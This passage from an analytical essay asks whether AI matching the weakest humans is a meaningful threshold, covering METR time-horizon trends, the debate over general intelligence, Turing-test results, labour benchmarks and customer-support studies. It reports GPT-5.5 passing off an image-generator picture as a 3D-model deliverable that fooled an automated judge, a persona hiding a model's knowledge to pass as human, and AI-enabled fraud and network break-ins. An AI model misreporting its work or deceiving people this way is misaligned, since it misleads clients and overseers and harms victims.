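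A different group of skilled people would change the horizons much more than the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data and found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the November pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

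### Jumps, noise and faster growth

Single results on METR's chart can look like jumps. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in early 2026, twice that of the leading model two months earlier. With a doubling time of four months, that is four months of progress in two. But the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the new model could have been anywhere from no better than the old one to about 14 months of progress ahead. Even 14 months would be far short of a ten-year jump.

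The next surprise was Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to the chart in May. Its horizon was around 16 hours, and METR considered its own older tasks unreliable beyond that point. Marcus responded to the alarm that followed in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, pointing out that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers more kinds of tasks. The top score on that index rose by about 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or 11 a year. At that rate, meeting the ten-year bar would require a single jump of about 110 points.

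The evidence for a change in the rate of growth is better. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. In November 2026, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the line through the models' test scores suddenly gets steeper around October 2025. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research.

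Whether this looks like a jump depends partly on which models are counted. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with a single step at Mythos and no change in pace afterwards. The internal models, which the public had not seen, rule that out, but they don't rule out a jump combined with a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay replotted the scores and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

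The faster pace may not extend to everyday tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* adds that horizons for real work inside OpenAI are much shorter than METR's chart suggests, and that they grew more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on the chart had predicted.

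### The argument from other apes

Some researchers expect a future jump regardless of how AI has progressed so far. Their best-known argument compares humans with other apes. In 2008, Yudkowsky pointed out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only humans build cities and do physics. A small change in brain design seems to have made an enormous difference in ability. He took this as weak evidence for a critical threshold in general intelligence, where adding the last necessary part makes a mind far more powerful.

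If that is right, the threshold lies between chimpanzees and people. Nearly everyone at the low end of human ability can talk, plan a day and learn from instructions, so they are past it. An AI system approaching the low end should then jump in ability at about the time it arrives. This makes the argument more relevant to the low end than to any other part of the human range.

AI Impacts replies that evolution selected animals for surviving and having offspring, not for their ability to do physics. By that standard, it is unclear that humans are much further ahead of earlier apes than those apes were of simpler animals. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that evolution favoured intelligence only now and then, when it helped in social competition, and that human intelligence grew quickly during one period when this pressure was strong. AI developers, by contrast, have been trying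 to make their systems more capable all along, so they would probably have built and sold the equivalent of a slightly less able human before reaching human level.

Another reply is that much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from what groups accumulate rather than from individual ability. People have language, so each generation can start from what earlier ones worked out. A person who had to invent everything alone would look far less impressive beside a chimpanzee. Young children did learn the odd-one-out test of the 1960s faster than chimpanzees, but that difference was much smaller than the difference between how the two species live. If culture explains most of the gap, a language model can benefit from it without crossing a threshold, because its training text already contains a large part of human culture.

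The change in the brain was also fairly large, since a human brain has about three times the volume of a chimpanzee's. Some people infer from this that extra computing power should bring outsized gains near the human level. But AI Impacts points out that if more hardware were such a cheap way to improve, developers would be using a great deal of it long before they reached that level. The gains would then come gradually, as developers could afford more hardware.

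AI progress so far doesn't show the predicted jump. Chess programs improved at about the same pace inside the human range as above it, and language models passed through school mathematics over several generations. Defenders of the argument can answer that these systems have narrow skills and haven't yet reached the general intelligence that separates people from chimpanzees. That is possible, but it leaves the argument with only one example, human evolution, which differs from AI development in the respects that matter. The argument would be much stronger if someone showed that individual humans far outperform apes on a skill that evolution had favoured in both.

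### Other reasons to expect a jump

Some technologies do nothing until every part is in place. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of the atomic bomb, since a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. Aircraft also arrived suddenly, partly because so few people were working on them that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row. Guns, by contrast, improved gradually, and early ones were in some ways worse than crossbows. Far too many people and too much money are now devoted to AI for it to resemble early aviation, so a jump would have to come from adding a missing piece, as with the bomb. The closest recent candidate is the reinforcement learning that taught models to reason at length. *METR Time Horizons* links it to faster growth, and predicts that growth will slow again once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.

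AI that improves AI could also produce very rapid progress, but AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before. To cause a discontinuity, AI would have to go suddenly from being no help in research to being able to do it alone. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a more gradual start, with AI already speeding up research while people still direct much of it. The feedback could still become extremely fast, and people living through it might not care whether it was technically a discontinuity.

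AI's uneven abilities are a more ordinary reason for jumps. A self-driving car can't replace a driver until it copes with every situation on the road. By then it may be far better than any person at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would jump when self-driving cars replaced human drivers. Similarly, a household robot that learned to load the dishwasher would also read and calculate better than almost any human cleaner.

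AI Impacts argues that machines usually assist people before they replace them. A household can already ask a language model to read a medicine label and check the bills, without waiting for a robot that can also wash the dishes. When that robot arrives, most of the improvement in reading and arithmetic will have come years earlier, so the sudden change will be in physical chores such as washing dishes.

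## Whether matching the weakest humans is a meaningful threshold

Reaching the low end of human ability may matter even if AI gets there smoothly. Suppose a river rises two centimetres an hour beside a town with a three-metre flood wall. The town stays dry for days, and then another two centimetres put water in the streets. Three metres is a threshold because the wall is that high, although the river rises at the same rate throughout.

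Crossing the threshold in the flood example changes the consequences, while crossing other thresholds changes only which description is correct. The boundary in those cases may be blurry. For example, nobody can name the number of hairs below which a man is bald, even though some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't.

Matching the weakest people might be a meaningful threshold in two ways. A machine that does so might deserve to be called generally intelligent, as those people are, or employers might begin to replace workers with it.

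### The case that AI already has general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problems instead of just one. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in the journal *Nature*, that current language models have it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, although each of them makes mistakes and lacks some abilities.
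2. We should judge machines by the same standard as people.
3. Current models match or exceed many people in the breadth and depth of their abilities.

The standard is an individual person, who can be quite weak at many things. In the OECD's literacy results, many adults struggle to find one fact in a short text, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. If they have it, the threshold for general intelligence can't be above the low end of human ability.

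Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the argument's informal starting definition, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. If this covered everything that some human can do, no individual would pass, since nobody can interpret from Danish, prove theorems and compose symphonies as well as professionals in each field, so the requirements have to be looser. According to Johnson, who describes the argument for the University of California, the four researchers require breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human way of thinking or superhuman abilities. They accept that any exact boundary would be arbitrary, but they think there are clear cases on both sides, since people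 have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

For the second premise, Chen and colleagues point out that we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads. Our confidence builds up from many such observations.

The evidence for the third premise comes in three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary discovery, which very few people ever achieve. In February, the researchers placed the leading models on the first two levels. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 arguably belong on the third, though only in one field.

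### What the Turing test result adds

Part of the evidence for the lowest level is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it with 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators judged the machine to be the person.

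| Machine | Students | Prolific workers | All 1,023 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 playing a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1 playing a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a shy 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang, wrote very short replies and didn't show broad knowledge of the world. It therefore passed the Turing test partly by appearing to know less than it did. This tactic made sense because interrogators who took ignorance as a sign of a real person were right more often than most other interrogators.

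The interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so they mostly weren't testing for intelligence. ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, did about as well as GPT-4o, partly because some interrogators thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Jones and Bergen call the test a measure of humanlikeness, but they add that tricks of style can't fully explain GPT-4.5's success, since it had to seem more human than an actual person in the same game.

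Real people don't reliably pass the Turing test either. In an earlier version with one conversation at a time, interrogators judged people to be human only 67% of the time and GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time (Jones and Bergen, 2024, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*). The result is good evidence that models can hold an adequate short conversation, which is all that the lowest level requires. But it can't rank a model against weak or strong people, because being mistaken for a chatbot doesn't make someone less intelligent.

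### Gaps in people and gaps in machines

The blog post *Turing cycles* questions whether intelligence is a single thing that people and machines could share. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. If so, human intelligence has no single low end for a machine to reach. Chen and colleagues mention, but set aside, the more radical view that general intelligence doesn't exist even in people.

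Other critics accept the first premise but deny that people's gaps excuse those of machines. In a comment on the Daily Nous article, Elisa Freschi objects to comparing human errors with the "hallucinations" of language models, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In her view, a model picks the wrong statistical association and so makes mistakes that no person would make. Another commenter adds that a philosophy professor can usually say which topics they are shaky on, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable.

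Chen and colleagues anticipated this objection, replying that people also have false memories and biases and assert them confidently. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that making errors rules out intelligence. But it doesn't address what causes the errors, and knowing the causes helps predict the next one. So when a model fails at an easy task, researchers should vary the task, as psychologists do with infants, until they know why it failed.

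### What behaviour can show

Several objections concern the second premise. In the same comment thread, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that a sufficiently large look-up table could give the right reply to anything typed into it, but nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who filled it in. He concludes that how a system works is relevant evidence, and that considering it isn't prejudice. A shopper can identify fruit at a glance, but shouldn't trust a glance once she knows people have been making convincing imitations.

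The look-up table shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. It is less useful as an argument against a particular model, because the model's answers have to come from somewhere. Nobody at Anthropic could have stored a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Claude before the proof existed, so Claude's builders can't be its source in the way that the people who fill in a look-up table are the source of its answers. Levent Alpöge's guidance did contribute to the proof.

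In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) makes a related objection to Chen and colleagues, who compare the outputs of people and language models as if both were black boxes. He argues that only the human mind is one. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, which is to predict the next piece of text. He thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do, without invoking intelligence. In his view, establishing general intelligence in a machine would require finding behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

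People might one day fail this standard. If neuroscientists worked out completely how the brain produces speech, that mechanism would explain everything people say, and people would presumably still be intelligent. Vannacci could answer that we formed the concept of intelligence by observing people, so they count as intelligent whatever neuroscience finds. But then his objection depends much more on what the word originally referred to than on black boxes.

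The known principle, that these models predict text, also explains less than it seems to, because it applies both to a model that fails at long division and to one that proves theorems. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

### Benchmark success and generality

The third premise drew the longest published reply. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that high test scores don't establish general intelligence. AGI originally meant competence that holds up across many environments and in new situations, and they accuse Chen and colleagues of replacing this with success on a set of tests. Companies have strong financial reasons to train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material, so a model can do well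 on a test and much worse when conditions change slightly.

They also argue that the same answer can come from different processes. In one comparison, people and models often agreed on how reliable news sources were. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings. The agreement on clear cases therefore hid a difference that would matter to anyone relying on the models for unclear ones.

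Part of the reply is already out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down the models' first solutions to open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques, on problems that might be obscure rather than deep. That was reasonable early in the year, but it doesn't describe the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Their point about generality has held up better, since a system that can prove the hypothesis may still overlook a child who needs picking up from school. They also cite an estimate that AI automation will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence about intelligence, because companies adopt technology slowly for many reasons unrelated to how capable it is.

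Critics also argue that models lack essential abilities, such as acting on their own goals. Chen and colleagues respond by comparing a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it only spoke when asked a question. They answer the objection that models lack bodies by arguing that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence.

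In a comment on Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals, and that some theorists value a body mainly because it lets a system learn from the results of its actions. Daniel Story, another commenter, notes that the definition of general intelligence refers to the tasks humans can do, some of which involve movement. If Chen and colleagues measure machines against people, they can't easily dismiss an appeal to a human ability as human-centred bias. A clear alternative would be to restrict the definition to tasks that need no body. The claim would then be that AI has passed the low end of general intelligence except for physical skills, and housework would no longer count against it.

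### Amnesia, blindness and infancy

The first premise relies on people who lack an ability but are still generally intelligent, so such people are a good test of the argument. Another commenter, David Duffy, compares models to neurological patients who can't recall earlier conversations or who are blind without realizing it. He doesn't think people with such deficits lack general intelligence.

A woman with amnesia so severe that she forgets every conversation within minutes can still discuss the newspaper in front of her, spot a flaw in an argument and work out a bill. It would be strange to say that she had lost her general intelligence. So we can't conclude that GPT-5 lacks general intelligence just because it got no points for storing new memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. We would say the same of someone who was born with her condition and could somehow do all these things,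 so it doesn't matter that she learned what she knows when her memory still worked.

A man who has been blind from birth can't answer questions about a photograph, but only because he can't see it. If someone tells him how wide the van and the gap in the photograph are, he will know whether the van fits. Whether his case excuses a model that does badly with pictures depends on what the model gets wrong. A model that misjudges the photograph should get the same question in words. If it then answers correctly, its weakness resembles blindness, and if it still fails, it lacks some understanding that the blind man has.

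These two cases support the first premise, but they don't establish the whole argument. Each person lacks one ability and can rely on the others, whereas a model may have poor memory, poor vision, no body and little sense of its own errors all at once. Gaps that are harmless separately may be harmful together. Applying the argument to a particular model therefore requires evidence that its combination of gaps is harmless, and people who lack only one ability can't provide that evidence.

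The hardest case for this threshold is a six-month-old infant, who can't converse, read or count. Almost any chatbot would outscore her on every written test. If she has general intelligence, it would have to lie in her ability to learn, and a model's high scores are evidence only of what it can already do. If she doesn't have it yet, then some people lack it, and outscoring the weakest humans doesn't prove that a machine has it.

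Chen and colleagues discuss learning, but not infants. They answer the complaint that models need far more data than children by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one. This works for people who have finished learning, but the infant hasn't mastered anything yet and has only her way of learning. A better answer would be that models now learn some new things quickly too. On ARC-AGI-3, models worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and needed fewer moves than the median person. But they learned within one session, whereas the infant will keep what she learns for years.

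For adults, the argument is fairly good, because many of the usual reasons for denying general intelligence to AI would also deny it to some people. But calling a system generally intelligent doesn't change what it can do, and the consequences depend on what people use it for.

### When a machine can do a job

A machine that did everything the weakest competent clerk in an office does, equally well and for less money, could replace that clerk. Tests usually cover only part of a job. If the machine handles nine of the clerk's ten duties, somebody still has to do the tenth.

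The effect on jobs depends on whether the duties can be separated. An office with ten such clerks could give the machine the nine duties and keep one clerk to do the tenth duty for the whole office. Nine clerks would lose their jobs even though the machine can't do the whole job of any one of them. A home help's duties are harder to separate, because someone has to be in the house anyway.

How reliable the machine must be depends on costs. Suppose a clerk's letter costs *w* to write and a machine's draft costs *m*. A person checks every draft at a cost of *c* and rewrites the bad ones. If a share *p* of the drafts is good, the machine saves money when:

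$$m + c + (1-p)\,w < w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{m+c}{w}$$

If a clerk's letter costs $5, a machine's draft costs 10 cents and checking the draft costs $1, the machine is worth using once 22% of its drafts are good, far below the level of any competent clerk. If a proper check costs $4, because the checker has to read the whole file, 82% of the drafts must be good.

Without checks, mistakes reach the customer. If each one costs *L* and the clerk gets a share *q* of letters right, the machine is cheaper as long as:

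$$q - p < \frac{w - m}{L}$$

The machine can be about 24 percentage points less reliable than the clerk when a mistake costs $20, but only half a point less reliable when a mistake costs $1,000. So even for the same letters and the same machine, the reliability an employer needs can be well below that of the weakest clerk or almost equal to that of the clerk it is compared with.

The workers who lose their jobs needn't be the weakest. An employer who keeps a clerk at the 10th percentile accepts work of that quality. If a much cheaper machine can match it, the employer may use the machine in place of better clerks too, because their extra quality is no longer worth their wages.

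### From test scores to whole projects

The Remote Labor Index is closer to real work than most benchmarks. Its projects are freelance commissions that clients paid for, such as floor plans, advertising videos and jewellery designs. Human judges decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% by the middle of 2026, less than eight months later. The leading models have changed since, so the current figure is probably higher.

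Even this benchmark doesn't measure the low end of human ability. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the freelancers had each worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on the platform where they found clients. An AI that fell short of them might still match a beginner who gets occasional commissions.

How well models do depends heavily on the kind of work. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of the tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations and consists mostly of research and writing, but on only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Difficulty for people doesn't explain which of those projects fail, since the success rate doesn't fall as projects take people longer, though Mertens and colleagues found that it fell slightly for written tasks. Models can take minutes to finish some digital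 art that would take a person hours, but they can't properly transcribe a piece of music.

Supervision is a large part of the cost. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of people. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges had accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator rather than from the 3D model it was supposed to build. To detect this, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file, a kind of computer work that AI still does badly. So for now a person has to check the work, and would have to go through about six of Claude Fable 5's projects to find one that is good enough.

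Failed attempts also cost money. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it used the full amount every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, while clients had paid the freelancers about $600 on average. The true cost is lower because most projects don't reach the limit, but it is still much higher than the price of a single attempt.

Even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could hold these jobs. Brand and Burnham point out that the benchmarks supply clear instructions and the necessary files, and that the AI delivers its work once. Real clients change their minds, forget to mention things and ask for revisions. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do.

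### Customer support and the weakest workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI and weak workers, examined how AI can help them. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. An assistant built on a GPT model read the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents received the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting.

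On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The fifth of agents who had ranked lowest on speed, success and customer satisfaction improved by 36%, while the highest fifth resolved no more problems per hour than before and did slightly worse on quality. After two months with the assistant, new agents did as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it.

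The lowest fifth of agents gained about half a resolved problem per hour. If that was a 36% increase, they went from roughly 1.4 to 1.9, close to the earlier average of about 2 for all agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the best agents' methods, which would explain why those agents gained so little. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still did better than they had before using it, so some of the gain was real learning.

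The study didn't test whether the AI was better than the weakest agents. It compared agents with and without help, and the AI never answered customers alone. Agents followed only about 38% of its suggestions, and it might have done much worse without someone to reject the rest. A tool can help the weakest workers most without being able to do their job, just as a spell-checker helps poor spellers most but can't write a letter.

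Newer evidence from Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, confirms the pattern but also gives a reason for caution. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from early 2024 with 5,940 customer service agents, all in their first year. About half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that proposed a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The table groups agents by their customer ratings before the experiment.

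| Agents by earlier rating | Change in rating (out of 5) | Change in dissatisfied customers | Change in length of chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | −21.5 points | −5.9% |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | −5.1 points | no clear change |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | −2.1 points | −2.3% |
| Fourth fifth | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | +7.0 points | no clear change |

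With the assistant, customers liked the service more on average, but they came back with the same problem within three days just as often as before, probably because company rules still limited what agents could offer. For the highest fifth of agents, repeat contacts rose by almost one percentage point.

Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. Agents handle two or three chats at once, and the best ones spent more time away from each customer when they used the assistant. Blind trust in it is a less likely cause, since the best agents used it in only 18% of their chats, compared with 39% for the weakest.

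The gain of 0.81 is suspiciously large, since the effects in the table average about 0.16 and the overall effect in the experiment was 0.04. Some agents with the worst ratings in a four-week period were also just unlucky and would have improved anyway. The comparison with agents who had no assistant should correct for most of this, but the size of the gain is still less reliable than its direction.

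Such assistants could help or hurt weak workers. If AI brings novices close to the average, a company may hire more of them. It may also decide that experience is no longer worth paying for, or improve the assistant until it can replace the agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they had no data on wages or hiring and can't say which will happen. At Alibaba, customers already have to go through a chatbot before reaching a person. If the chatbot handles the easy cases, agents are left with the difficult ones and need more skill to be competent.

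Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Some may have blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others may have replaced people without announcing it. The figure also doesn't show which workers lost their jobs, or whether the least able went first.

### Why human level is a poor marker of danger

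An AI system can be worse than people in many respects and still beat them. Matching the weakest humans may therefore not work as an early warning, and failures at laundry may not be reassuring, even though people often treat human-level AI as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Early chess programs that beat grandmasters probably judged positions less well, but made up for it by calculating far more moves. Go programs that had beaten the best players in the world turned out to lack a skill that seemed necessary for playing well, and amateurs could beat them by exploiting the gap.

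The same can happen outside games. In 2025, GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a five-minute conversation, and Jones and Bergen warn that this ability is useful for manipulating people and spreading false information. A machine can be used for fraud even if it can't load a dishwasher. It can also be less persuasive than a human fraudster and still deceive more people, because it can hold more conversations. Suppose a skilled criminal deceives one person in five but has time for only 50 conversations. He would deceive 10 people, while a machine that deceives one in a hundred over 10,000 conversations would deceive 100.

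Harm also requires less reliability than work does. An employee has to get nearly every letter right, but an attacker can ignore failures. If each attempt to break into a computer network succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a success rate of 1% and 500 attempts, this is about 99%. A system that fails 99 times in a hundred would be useless as a clerk and could be very dangerous as a burglar. (In reality, failed attempts may alert the defenders, which lowers the odds.)

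Reaching human level in everything isn't necessarily dangerous. A machine exactly as good as one average researcher, and no faster or cheaper, would speed up research about as much as hiring one more person. The risk would come from running thousands of copies at high speed, or from skills far above human level in a few areas.

Human level is a convenient shorthand, but it is more useful to ask what a particular harm requires and whether AI can do it. A machine that could do everything people can do could also do the harmful things, but AI may become dangerous before then. A weakness is reassuring only if the harm depends on the missing skill and the system can't get around it. For example, a model that can't handle laboratory equipment can't make a poison by itself, but it may be able to persuade or pay someone who can.

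In AI research, models reached the relevant level before they reached human level at every task. By METR's estimate, they were already speeding up Anthropic's research while they were still failing to put dishes into a dishwasher.
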